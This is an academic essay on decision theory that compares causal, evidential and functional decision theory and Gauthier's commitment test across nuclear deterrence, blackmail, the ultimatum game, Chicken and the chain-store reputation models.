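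His final test compares two expectations. The first is how well the agent's life will go if he does the best thing compatible with his commitment. The second is how well it would have gone if he had never made a commitment of that kind. If the first is at least as good as the second, he should keep the commitment, even though breaking it would now be better still. If the first is worse, the commitment has proved foolish and he should do whatever is best from now on.

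Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, mutual help is worth 8, and taking help without returning it is worth 10. Returning the help passes the test because 8 is more than 5, although under CDT he should take the 10. Drinking the toxin also passes, because getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

Threats fare differently. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane decay if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the threatener with no usable lane. He would have preferred to make no threat and maintain the lane alone. Anyone who threatens to do something worse for himself than giving in faces the same comparison, so if his threat doesn't work, carrying it out will normally fail the test. If he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely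 make the threat.

Gauthier changed his mind because he thought that a threatener learns something new when his threat fails. The threatener made the threat because he thought it was his best course, and he now knows that it wasn't. The farmer who has received help learns no such thing, because his assurance produced the result he wanted.

Although Gauthier was a forerunner of FDT, his test falls between FDT and CDT. Unlike CDT, it considers the earlier commitment, but it also takes account of how things have turned out. Gauthier shows that this can leave an agent worse off. Suppose there is one chance in five that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0. A promise to help regardless is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, to the farmer on average, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it,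 so by Gauthier's test he shouldn't keep it. The neighbour can get 9 without helping, but would average only 0.8 × 10, or 8, by helping someone who reciprocates four times in five. He therefore refuses, and the farmer gets 5. A farmer following FDT would help even if he was unlucky, provided that the neighbour could foresee this, and would average 6.4.

### The same strike under three theories

Let *h* be the harm of the nuclear attack and *c* the further harm of a return strike, both as judged by the person deciding whether to retaliate. As in the punishment game, CDT and EDT both recommend restraint after the attack, because retaliating would only add *c* to the loss. Gauthier's test also recommends restraint if the threat stood alone, because retaliating would bring the loss to *h* + *c*, while without the threat the country would have lost at most *h*.

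Under FDT, the leader again compares policies. If the chance of an attack is *p* without a policy of retaliating and *r* with it, retaliating is better when *r*(*h* + *c*) is less than *ph*. If the return strike would do as much harm as the attack, the policy must cut the chance of an attack by more than half, such as from 2 per cent to below 1 per cent. If it would do nine times as much harm, because the leader fears famine or cares about foreign civilians, the policy must cut the chance by more than 90 per cent. So even an FDT agent should not retaliate if he thinks the strike would do far more harm than the attack and the threat would have added little deterrence.

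Gauthier defended some retaliation by considering policies instead of single threats. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts prices. If retaliating on a particular occasion costs more than it brings in, but still leaves the firm better off than if it had never had the policy, then it is rational to retaliate. But Gauthier excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if he had to carry them out. The disaster would outweigh everything gained from the policy, so no rational agent could sincerely make such a threat.

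| Situation | CDT | Gauthier's 1994 test | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer has received help, and returning it is worth 8 | Do not help | Help | Help |
| The farmer has received help, but returning it is worth 0 | Do not help | Do not help | Help |
| A nuclear threat standing alone has failed | Do not retaliate | Do not retaliate | Retaliate if the policy reduced the risk enough |
| A long-standing nuclear policy has failed | Do not retaliate | Retaliate only if the country is still better off than with no such policy | Retaliate if the policy reduced the risk enough |

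The last row is harder to apply than Gauthier's remarks suggest. If a country's deterrent had held off an attack for fifty years, the country might be better off, even after retaliating, than if it had never had a deterrent. If nobody would have attacked in those years even without the deterrent, the country would be worse off. Under Gauthier's test, a submarine commander might have to work out whether the deterrent had prevented an attack during the Cold War before deciding whether to fire.

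Gauthier admitted that, on his account, someone might need to make an apocalyptic threat to escape serious misfortune and be unable to make it sincerely. An FDT agent could make that threat, but if it failed, the agent would have to carry it out, knowing that this would lead to disaster. Gauthier concluded that no account of rational deliberation can make an agent's life go best from the standpoint of every moment in it.

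### Who has to choose

Once a state has been destroyed, a causal reasoner has no reason to retaliate for the sake of a reputation staked in advance, because the state has no later rounds in which to use it. Retaliation might help other countries by making their own threats more believable, and a causal reasoner who cared about those countries could count that, but would have to weigh this speculative benefit against millions of deaths. A limited attack is different, because the country survives and the enemy could strike again.

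Whether retaliation is rational under CDT also depends on what the leader wants. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, cites Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On that view, a leader who wanted revenge above everything else could rationally retaliate, though Kroon notes that many philosophers now reject such a purely instrumental conception of rationality.

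A prime minister writes the letter before any attack, when a causal reasoner would normally welcome a chance to commit himself. But a secret order to retaliate deters nobody, because foreign governments cannot read it, and it does further harm if an attack comes. Under CDT, a prime minister who is confident of secrecy should therefore sound resolute in public and write "do not retaliate" in the letter. Kavka granted that bluffing is usually promising, and this bluff is unusually hard to expose because nobody will read the sealed letter in peacetime.

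FDT could recommend ordering retaliation even when the order is secret, if foreign governments can predict what this particular prime minister will write. EDT could recommend this too, because he does not yet know whether an attack will come.

Case (2026), in *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning*, writes that British politicians and naval officers have sole control over the use of the deterrent. A commander who opened a letter ordering retaliation would still have to decide whether to obey it. Lewis argued that submarine crews should obey an order to fire because it comes from someone who shares their aims and probably knows more than they do, and because obedience is their only hope of acting together. A letter written months or years earlier gives a commander no information about the attack, although identical letters would help the submarines to act alike. A commander who followed CDT and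 was sure that a strike would do no good would disobey, so an enemy has to predict the commander's decision as well as the prime minister's.

Transferring the submarine to an ally changes the problem more. A surviving United States would still have adversaries to deter, and its response could affect its reputation. An American president might therefore have causal reasons to retaliate that no one in a destroyed Britain could have.

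Kavka writes that a state can also make its threat credible by handing control of its weapons to people known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. With a machine, nobody has to choose whether to retaliate after the attack. CDT, EDT and FDT can all recommend installing it beforehand if the enemy will know about it and the deterrence is worth the risk. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's 1984 calculation made sense only if some precommitment of this kind ensured retaliation.

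Gauthier argued that if it would be worth spending the night before the toxin is due strapped to a couch, with a tube ready to deliver it at eight, it must be better simply to decide to drink the toxin and sleep comfortably. By Gauthier's later test, a rational person could not decide to carry out a lone nuclear threat, so this argument does not extend to that case. Such a person would need the machine, whereas an FDT agent could do without it if others could predict the agent well enough.

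An automatic system has dangers that a resolute person might avoid. It could not consider whether restraint would save the survivors, and it might fire after a false alarm. If it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by one in a thousand but started a nuclear war by mistake once every five hundred years on average, it would cause two wars for every one it prevented.

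## Blackmail, unfair offers and the game of Chicken

Supporters of FDT claim that blackmailers leave an FDT agent alone because he refuses to pay them, and that people seldom wrong him because he punishes those who do. But a policy of punishing wrongdoers is also a threat, and a wrongdoer who followed FDT might refuse to give in to it, just as the FDT agent refuses to give in to blackmail.

### Why an FDT agent refuses to pay

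Yudkowsky and Soares explain the refusal with a problem they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless he sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, and she can't stop the program once it starts, so she starts it only if she predicts that he will pay.

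Once the victim has received the blackmailer's letter, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because losing 1,000 dollars is better than losing a million. The blackmailer can foresee this, which makes CDT and EDT agents good targets. Either agent would have paid beforehand to bind himself to refuse.

Under FDT, he considers what would follow from each way of responding to such a letter. If he would pay, she has almost certainly started the program and he loses 1,000 dollars, whereas if he would refuse, she has almost certainly left him alone. He therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

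His refusal is costly punishment. It leaves him 999,000 dollars worse off than paying would, and it costs the blackmailer a million dollars as well as the payment she expected. He is in B's position in the punishment game, and the letter corresponds to the defection.

Refusing is the better policy as long as the share of refusers she blackmails by mistake is smaller than the demand divided by the damage, which is 0.1 per cent here. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar case. A researcher obtains the source code of an AI system that trades on the stock market, and releases a computer virus that will crash the market unless the system pays him 100 million dollars. The crash would cost the researcher and the system at least 150 million dollars each. If it cost exactly that, an FDT agent should refuse unless the researcher mistakenly targets more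 than two thirds of refusers. An FDT agent is therefore hard to extort for a large sum, but may have to give in when the demand is small compared with the damage.

EDT agents are also vulnerable to a scheme that involves no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, there is a 0.4 per cent chance that a scandal will cost the trading system 150 million dollars. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the system would pay him 100 million dollars if he asked. He asks only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse, and he explains this in his message. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be excellent evidence that there is no scandal. A system that pays when asked loses about 100 million dollars on average, whereas one that refuses loses 0.6 million. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, since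 paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

### Donald and Stormy

Schwarz uses blackmail to illustrate the traditional view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. If she does, he could refuse and expose her, but this would also make the indiscretion public, which would hurt him more than paying. If she knew that he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would not try. On the traditional view, Donald would be better off if he were irrational, but paying is still the rational choice, whereas under FDT it is rational to expose her.

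Schwarz considers this verdict insane, and it does look insane in his example, where a man could escape ruin by paying one dollar. But if ruin is as bad as losing a million dollars, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz is entitled to stipulate such a blackmailer, and he does say that she is extremely reliable. In practice, though, nobody could know that a real blackmailer was that reliable, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar.

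Schwarz's objection that a disposition can be useful without making the act rational applies here as it did to the punishment game. He also objects to how FDT evaluates refusing. Refusing is supposed to help mainly because the agent probably never receives a demand, but an agent who receives no demand doesn't refuse one. FDT therefore recommends an act because of what happens in situations where nobody performs it, and Schwarz thinks FDT's supporters should stop describing these as situations that would arise if the agent refused.

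One of FDT's defenders answered that the man reading the letter shouldn't assume he is real. He might be the version of himself that the blackmailer imagines while deciding whether to write, and if he would refuse, he very probably is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understands the defender's point but doesn't think it is relevant to rational choice.

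### Threats and deterrents

Suppose a threat-fulfiller, who carries out every threat he makes, meets a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to one. He adopted his policy because people who foresee it tend to do as he asks, and she adopted hers because people who foresee it tend not to threaten her. In the punishment game, she defects and he punishes her, so she gets −3 and he gets −7. Either could have avoided the punishment by being more flexible, but each had reason to think flexibility would invite exploitation.

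An agent who follows FDT is meant to carry out threats against defectors and ignore threats from blackmailers. If two such agents meet, they need a way to tell deterrence from blackmail. Some of FDT's supporters propose asking whether the other party would do the harmful act even if it could not influence anyone. If so, the other party is only announcing what they will do anyway, and the agent should take it into account. If they would do it only to influence people, it is a threat and the agent should ignore it.

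This is close to Schelling's distinction between a warning and a threat, which one can often apply by asking whether the listener benefits from hearing the message. Suppose a robber would rather shoot a victim who resists than run away empty-handed. The victim benefits from knowing this. If the robber would rather run away, hearing the threat leaves the victim worse off, because the robber would have left if he couldn't make himself understood.

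Unlike Schelling's distinction, the proposed test also depends on how the other party came to have his preferences. If he made himself vengeful so that people would give in, or if somebody else made him so for that purpose, his vengeance still counts as a threat. The test therefore affects Schwarz's suggestion that a proud enough Donald would rather ruin Stormy than pay, which would make refusing rational even under CDT. Donald is giving her a warning if he has always been proud, but a threat if he cultivated his pride to discourage blackmailers. However, people may have a capacity for revenge because it helped their ancestors to influence others, and it is unclear whether the test should take origins that distant into account.

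Eviction for unpaid rent is a standard example of something that is not a threat. If a tenant stops paying, his landlord would rather let the flat to somebody else, and would do so even if it changed nobody's behaviour, so an FDT agent pays his rent. This test of whether the landlord would act anyway was meant to answer critics who had pointed out that anyone who ignored every demand of the form "pay or lose your house" would soon be homeless.

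It does so only for landlords with the right motives. An eviction may cost a landlord more in legal fees and lost rent than he could recover from a new tenant, and he may go ahead only to keep his other tenants paying. According to the test, he is then making a threat that the tenant should ignore. But the tenant will lose his home whatever the landlord's motive, and he may not know what that motive is.

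Criminal punishment is more contentious. Prison keeps dangerous people away from potential victims, so a state would have reason to use it even if it deterred nobody. But punishment meant purely as a deterrent is a threat by the proposed test, and some supporters of FDT conclude that it would not work on people more intelligent than we are. Critics reply that the state will still want to punish a criminal as an example to others, however clever he is. They add that if almost everyone benefits from preventing crime, a population of clever people should be able to make punishment work at least as well as existing societies do.

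The critics have the stronger argument, at least for a single offender. FDT gives someone a reason to ignore a threat only if the threat depended on how he was likely to respond. A blackmailer chooses her victim because she expects him to pay, but a legislature sets the penalty for burglary for millions of people and would not abolish it just because one burglar could not be deterred. Under FDT, a potential burglar should therefore take the penalty into account, even if its only purpose is to influence people. The case would be different if most potential burglars reasoned as he did and the legislature knew it.

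FDT's supporters also approve of some acts that the test would class as threats. In one of their examples, a man whose shirt was stolen spends more than it was worth to track down the thief, which he wouldn't do if this had no effect on thieves. He seems to differ from a blackmailer because he is only defending what is already his. When pressed about punishment, supporters have similarly said that clever people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly, which is a point about fairness, not about whether the government is trying to influence them.

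This suggests defining a threat differently, as an attempt to get more than one's fair share by being ready to do something costly. An FDT agent could then ignore threats and deter wrongdoing without inconsistency, and two such agents would not clash if they agreed about what was fair. But FDT is supposed to work for agents with any preferences, and it has no theory of who owns what. When the Eisenhower administration warned of massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin, it could call this deterrence, while a Soviet government that thought the Western powers had no right to be in Berlin could call it a threat.

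### Turning down an unfair offer

Supporters of FDT have developed a policy for dealing with people whose ideas of fairness differ from one's own. They usually explain it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The two play once and never meet again.

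Under CDT the responder should accept any offer above zero, because something is better than nothing. The same is true under EDT, since he has already seen the offer. A proposer who foresees this will offer 1 dollar and keep 9. If she foresaw that he would refuse anything below 5, she would offer 5. However, this policy gets him nothing from a proposer who offers 4 because she believes she deserves a little more.

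The responder can do better by accepting unfair offers some of the time. If the proposer offers 4 out of 10, she keeps 6 when he accepts. He therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so that she expects slightly less than the 5 she would get from a fair offer. In general, he accepts an offer of *x* below 5 with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*).

| Offer | Proposer keeps if he accepts | Chance that he accepts | His average |
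|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 83% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | just under 71% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | just under 63% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | just under 56% | 0.56 |

A responder could follow a simpler rule and accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer would still do best by offering 5, but the responder would refuse half of all fair offers. Under the policy in the table, he always accepts a fair offer, and accepts unfair ones about as often as he can without making them more profitable to the proposer than a fair one. A proposer can use the same policy. If she knows that a responder insists on 6, she can offer 6 just under five sixths of the time and otherwise make an offer that he will reject.

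Each refusal is a costly punishment, and there are no later rounds to justify it. A responder who turns down 4 dollars gives up that money to deprive the proposer of 6. Suppose he decides by rolling a die, and the result is to refuse. Under CDT, he should ignore the roll and take the money, but under FDT he should refuse, because the offers he gets depend on whether proposers expect him to follow the roll.

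The same idea would make B more lenient in the punishment game, where a chance of punishment just above one half is enough to deter A. If she defects anyway, punishing at that rate loses B about 1 on average, compared with 2 if he always punished.

### Swerving 97 per cent of the time

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −100. A fair solution would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average.

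Now suppose she refuses to toss the coin and commits to driving straight. Under CDT, he should swerve, since −1 is better than −100. Under the probabilistic policy, he swerves often enough to avoid most crashes, but too rarely for her to gain by refusing the coin toss. If he swerves with probability *p*, she gets 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than the average of 2 she would get from the coin toss if *p* is below 102/105, or about 0.971.

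So he swerves 97 per cent of the time. She averages 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss would have given her, and he averages −3.97. If he never swerved, he would also deter her, but he would lose 100 every time he met someone who had committed to driving straight anyway.

The 3 per cent of cases in which he drives on are hard to defend. He knows that she will not swerve, and he chooses a crash that leaves him 99 worse off than swerving would. He may be giving up his life, where in the ultimatum game he gave up a few dollars. He does it because of a roll of the dice, and because drivers who foresaw that he would act on the roll would have agreed to toss a coin.

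Whether the policy is worth having depends on how many people respond to it. Suppose some proposers in the ultimatum game foresee the responder's policy and make their best offer, while the rest offer 4 whatever he does. Compared with accepting everything, the probabilistic policy gains him 4 from each responsive proposer and loses him 0.67 on average against each of the others, so it is better if more than one proposer in seven is responsive. In Chicken, the policy gains him 3 against a responsive driver and loses him 2.97 against one who would have driven on regardless, so about half of drivers need to be responsive for it to be worthwhile.

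### Stones, hidden payoffs and rival ideas of fairness

The policy's supporters recommend treating an opponent who has made herself unresponsive just like any other, even if nothing can now change her behavior. Otherwise, people would have a reason to make themselves unresponsive. A driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder, and the supporters agree, because nobody rolled it at him to make him swerve. If somebody did, he should respond to that person's plan.

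In practice it can be hard to tell whether somebody is behind the boulder. Organisations sometimes handle complaints through employees who have no authority to offer compensation and therefore cannot give way. A customer who knows that the company arranged this on purpose can treat the employee's refusal as the company's. Otherwise he has to estimate how likely it is that the company did so, much as B had to estimate how many defectors were undeterrable.

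He also has to know what his opponent stands to gain. Suppose the other driver gets 50 rather than 5 when he swerves. The coin toss is now worth 24.5 to her, and he must swerve less than 83 per cent of the time for her to prefer the toss. If he wrongly believes that her gain is only 5, he swerves 97 per cent of the time, and she averages 45.5 by refusing the toss. An aggressive driver therefore has a reason to pretend that she gains little from winning. Supporters advise someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. In Chicken, this means a certain crash if the other driver has really committed herself to not swerving.

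His own policy may be just as hard for others to see. A driver who swerves 97 per cent of the time has an even chance of swerving in 23 encounters in a row, which would give him the same record as a driver who always swerves. An opponent would learn very little from watching him, so she would have to understand how he makes decisions.

People can also disagree about what is fair without either of them being greedy. Suppose two people earn 12 tokens by solving a puzzle together, and the effort costs one of them the equivalent of 3 tokens and the other 1. They could take 6 each, divide the tokens 9 to 3 in proportion to effort, or divide the net gain of 8 equally, which gives them 7 and 5. The last division follows from the Shapley value, a formula for sharing out what a group has earned according to what each member contributes. If the harder worker proposes 9 to 3 and her partner believes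 in 7 to 5, he should accept with a probability just under 7/9. They then lose all 12 tokens more than a fifth of the time.

Such losses are tolerable when people's ideas of fairness are close, and an attraction of the policy is that people who disagree slightly will usually still reach a deal. In real negotiations over many issues, their ideas may be much further apart. Critics suggest that the policy could then be nearly as destructive as never giving in, unless people revise their ideas when others keep refusing their offers. But a negotiator who revises his idea of fairness whenever he meets resistance is easy to exploit. Supporters would let children learn from refusals this way, but would not want an adult dealing with strangers to move towards a less equal division.

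The choice of starting point matters even more. A silk merchant might meet a series of highwaymen, each of whom can burn all his silk. If he treats half of his remaining silk as a fair share for each one, he will have an eighth left after three of them. He could instead refuse every time, on the grounds that a highwayman who contributes nothing deserves nothing. But if a highwayman offers to protect him from other robbers, the merchant has to work out what that service is worth.

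Nobody has derived the probabilistic policy from a formal version of FDT, and at least some of FDT's supporters regard this as an open problem. The difficulty is not only technical, because FDT's expected-utility formula contains nothing about fairness. If proposers foresaw the responder's policy perfectly and made their best reply, his best policy under the formula would be to refuse every offer below 9 dollars, which would get him 9. Someone who refuses offers below 5 but doesn't demand 9 must either value fairness for its own sake or expect other people to resist the larger demand.

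### Why the other side might not give way

That last possibility leads to the most serious objection. The probabilistic policy deters unfair offers only if proposers choose their offers in response to it. But the responder refuses to choose his policy in response to theirs, because he doesn't want them to exploit him, and critics ask why he should expect proposers to act differently.

A proposer could commit herself to offering 1 dollar whatever the responder's policy is, reasoning that many people will accept if they see that she won't offer more. The responder used the same reasoning when he committed himself to refusing unfair offers. Each policy works against someone who adapts to it, but neither player can be sure of meeting such a person. Similarly, a target who ignores threats so that people will stop making them is in the same position as a threatener who ignores refusals so that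 people will stop refusing.

The committed proposer may be acting sensibly. Suppose that she can't tell responders apart, and that those who follow the probabilistic policy accept an offer of 1 dollar 54 per cent of the time. She averages 4.86 dollars against them, slightly less than the 5 she would get from a fair offer, but she gets 9 from anybody who accepts everything. Offering 1 dollar therefore earns her more on average if more than about 3 per cent of responders accept everything. If half of them did, the other half would have to accept the offer less than one time in nine for a fair offer to earn her more.

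Some considerations favour the side resisting threats. Potential targets could agree among themselves to refuse, and a demand for an equal share is less likely to provoke a clash than a demand for nearly everything. Other considerations favour the aggressor, who may care little about the damage from a conflict or be very confident that the other side will back down. The critics who make the symmetry argument mostly expect intelligent agents to avoid disastrous conflicts, but they deny that FDT guarantees this.

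### Racing to commit

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. In Chicken, a CDT agent who learns that the other driver has thrown away her steering wheel will swerve. He therefore wants to throw away his own wheel first, and would rather not look at her car until he has. If both drivers think this way, they may both commit before either finds out what the other is doing.

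FDT seems to remove the need to commit quickly. An updateless agent responds to a commitment as he would have wanted to before he learned of it, so it makes no difference who committed first. The other driver gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel early if he will then drive on often enough to make her regret it. He can also take time to think, so he is less likely to overlook an obvious alternative and commit to something stupid.

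However, two updateless agents can still collide. If each decides to ignore the other's commitment, they are in effect choosing simultaneously. With the payoffs above, driving on is better for a driver who is more than about 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. Two drivers who are each 96 per cent sure of this will both drive on and get −100, although each followed the policy that looked best beforehand.

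Yudkowsky has objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, such an agent can safely learn anything, because he will use it only in ways his earlier self would have approved of. Information could harm him only if someone perversely punished him for having it, even though doing so also hurt the punisher. The critics accept that an updateless agent can look at the other car, but they worry about whether he should let what he sees affect his choice. Doing so lets him avoid a crash but allows the other driver to exploit his caution, while ignoring what he sees preserves his bargaining power at the risk of a crash. The right balance depends on his initial beliefs about other drivers, who may have started with different beliefs.

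If two agents knew that they reasoned in exactly the same way, each could treat its own choice as settling the other's, and they would choose a policy that worked well for both. Following the same decision theory is not enough for this, because two FDT agents may have different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet, make different simplifications, or have learned to bargain with different kinds of people. Even if sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on the same answer, they may face an important negotiation long before they are that intelligent.

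Greater intelligence may not make the problem easier either. A player who improves at the board game Go will find it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of themselves. As both sides in a negotiation become cleverer, they find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than the other side.

Yudkowsky also proposes that two sides who disagree about fairness approach each other in steps. When one side rejects an offer, the other replaces it with one that is worse for itself and very slightly worse for the side that refused. If both keep doing this, they eventually reach an outcome both can accept. That outcome wastes some of what they could have shared but is far better than a fight. Neither side gains by starting with a more extreme demand, because every further step leaves that side worse off.

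An aggressor who is confident enough might still decline to take part. If he agreed to the procedure, the other side would know that a disastrous fight was no longer possible and might demand more than it would otherwise have dared. If he expects the other side to back down without a fight, he does better by staying out. The other side could promise not to increase its demand if he joined, but he would have to believe the promise. To check it, he would need to know what the other side would have demanded if he had stayed out.

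## A chain store facing a series of challengers

In most of the cases so far, punishing could not benefit the injured party once the harm was done. It can benefit him if other people are watching, because anyone who sees him punish one defection may be less willing to commit the next. A causal reasoner may therefore punish to protect his reputation, meaning what others expect of him based on what they have seen him do.

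Economists worked out much of the theory of reputation with a story about a chain store. Suppose the chain has shops in twenty towns, and one town at a time, a local challenger decides whether to open her own shop. If she does, the chain can share the market with her or start a price war that hurts them both. Every challenger knows how the chain treated the ones before her. Opening a shop corresponds to defecting in the punishment game, and a price war corresponds to punishing, so we can use the same payoffs. The chain loses 5 whenever a challenger opens a shop and another 2 if it starts a price war. The challenger gains 3 if the chain shares the market and loses 3 if it starts a price war.

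### Unravelling from the last town

It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first challenger or two, since it will lose a little but the others will stay away. It should give way only in the last few towns, when there is hardly anyone left to deter.

Backward induction leads to a different answer. In the twentieth town, a price war would cost the chain 2 and there are no later challengers to deter. The chain will give way, and the challenger can foresee this, so she enters. Because she will enter whatever happens in the nineteenth town, the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All twenty challengers enter, and the chain loses 100 without ever fighting. If it could have convinced them all that it would fight, it would have lost nothing.

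In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found this disagreement between plausible behaviour and game theory disturbing. He thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people behave, and he discussed one with three levels of decision making.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how little the challengers learn. Suppose the chain ignored the argument and fought in each of the first fifteen towns. The sixteenth challenger would have seen fifteen price wars that she was certain would not happen. She would still be just as confident that the chain would give way to her, because the argument about the remaining towns is the same as before.

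Her confidence depends on common knowledge that the chain would rather share a market than fight over it. This is a strong assumption, because every challenger must know the chain's preference, know that the others know it, and so on without end.

CDT makes no such assumption, and a chain that follows CDT may believe that challengers will take its past conduct as a guide. In 1981 the economist Robert Rosenthal proposed treating games like this one as decision problems for a single player, who assigns probabilities to what might happen later. On this approach, the chain should fight in the nineteenth town if this would cut the chance of entry in the twentieth by more than 40 percentage points, because it would lose 2 by fighting and 5 if the twentieth challenger entered. The approach's weakness is that it assumes how the challengers will react instead of deriving their reactions from their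 interests.

### Imitating a firm that always fights

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, derived the challengers' reactions by assuming that the challengers see a small probability *p* that the chain is tough. A tough chain would rather fight an entrant than give way, perhaps because its owner enjoys a price war. An ordinary chain has the payoffs above and knows that it is ordinary, but the challengers do not know this. A tough chain always fights, so if the chain ever gives way, everyone concludes that it is ordinary, Selten's argument applies, and all the remaining challengers enter.

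An ordinary chain therefore has a reason to imitate a tough one, at least while there are enough towns left to protect. To find out how long the imitation lasts, let *b* be what a challenger gains by entering unopposed, divided by the harm a price war does her. Here *b* is 3/6, or 0.5. She stays out if she thinks the chance of a price war is greater than *b*.

In the last town, an ordinary chain gives way, so the chance of a price war is *p*. The challenger stays out only if *p* is greater than *b*.

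With two towns left and *p* below *b*, an ordinary chain has to randomize between fighting and giving way. If it always fought, the last challenger would learn nothing from a price war about which kind of chain she faced, so she would enter anyway and the chain would gain nothing by fighting. If it always gave way, she would take a price war as proof that the chain was tough and stay out, so an ordinary chain would want to start one. In equilibrium, it fights with the probability that makes a price war raise her estimate of the chance that it is tough to exactly *b*, which leaves her indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' theorem, her new estimate is *p* divided by the overall chance of a price war. That overall chance must therefore be *p*/*b*, which keeps the present challenger out if *p* is greater than *b*².

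Each extra town multiplies the threshold for *p* by *b*. With *n* towns left, including the present one, a challenger stays out if *p* is greater than *bⁿ* and enters if *p* is less. The table applies this rule when *p* is 0.01 and nobody has entered before.

| Towns left | *bⁿ* | Chance of a price war if she enters | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | 100% | Stays out |
| 7 | 0.008 | 64% | Stays out |
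| 6 | 0.016 | 32% | Enters |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4% | Enters |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1% | Enters |

So the chain risks a challenge only in the last six towns. In a series of 100 towns, the first 94 challengers would stay out, and an ordinary chain would lose 30 on average over the whole series, compared with 500 without the doubt. Kreps and Wilson note that even one chance in a thousand keeps challengers out while more than ten towns remain.

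When a challenger enters with six towns left, an ordinary chain fights her about 31 per cent of the time. If it does, the next challenger raises her estimate of the probability that the chain is tough from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and she stays out 40 per cent of the time. This is just enough to justify the price war, which costs 2, because a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 5 is also worth 2. Once the chain gives way to one challenger, all the later ones enter.

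The chain's threat to fight in the early towns is credible because fighting would be its best response if a challenger entered. The threat meets a requirement, similar to subgame perfection, that Kreps and Wilson devised for games in which players have private information. A causal reasoner in the chain's position would therefore fight in the first town, although he would not punish a one-off defection.

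The game has other equilibria, including some in which challengers would take a price war as a sign of weakness, so even a tough chain gives way. Kreps and Wilson set these aside as implausible. They show that if a price war never lowers the challengers' estimate of the chain's toughness, play must follow the pattern above, except at a few borderline values of *p*.

The calculation also gives later towns as much weight as the present one. A chain that cares much less about the future has little reason to imitate a tough one. With these payoffs, an ordinary chain gives way to the first entrant if it puts less than 2/7 as much weight on the next town as on the present one. Challengers then stay out only if they think the chain is more likely than not to be tough.

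### How small the doubt can be

Milgrom and Roberts, who developed their theory independently, reach similar results without assuming that anyone enjoys price wars. In their model the chain prefers sharing a market to fighting over it, but the challengers think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting. They suggest that challengers might suspect this because the price wars could be part of a larger contest, or because the chain could have committed itself in advance to fighting. Its managers might also decide as a group that has no single consistent aim, or they might have miscalculated.

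A chain that followed FDT might arouse the same suspicion. If challengers could foresee its decisions well enough, the chain would fight even in the last town. A chain that used ordinary causal reasoning could then have a reason to fight in the earlier towns, because challengers would think they might be facing an FDT chain.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate the maximum number of challengers that could enter against a chain that always fought. Suppose a challenger gets 0 if she meets a price war, 1 if she enters unopposed and at least 0.75 if she stays out. If the chance that the chain always fights is one in a thousand, at most four challengers will enter, however many towns there are. If the chance is one in a billion, at most fourteen will.

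A reputation can be effective even when every challenger knows that the chain is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts describe a case with two challengers and three equally likely situations. In the first situation, the chain always fights. In the second and third, it is ordinary, loses 0.2 by fighting and gains 1 whenever a challenger stays out. The chain cannot tell the second situation from the third. The first challenger always knows which situation holds, while the second challenger recognises the third but cannot tell the first from the second.

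In the third situation, both challengers know that the chain is ordinary. The chain still has to allow for the second situation, in which a price war with the first challenger would leave the other unsure and keep her out. Fighting costs it 0.2 and has an even chance of gaining it 1, so it would fight. The first challenger foresees this and stays out, even though she knows that the chain is ordinary and that the other challenger knows it too.

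These results depend on what the doubt is about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that the right kind of small doubt could produce almost any result, and they admit that game theory offers no way to choose among the kinds. Milgrom and Roberts find that adding a small chance that the chain always shares changes little, except that it encourages somebody to test the chain early. But real challengers might suspect something more specific, such as that the chain fights only grocers, and then a price war with a grocer would do nothing to deter a chemist. An ordinary causal reasoner can have good reason to fight in these models, but whether a particular firm has such a reason depends on what its rivals suspect.

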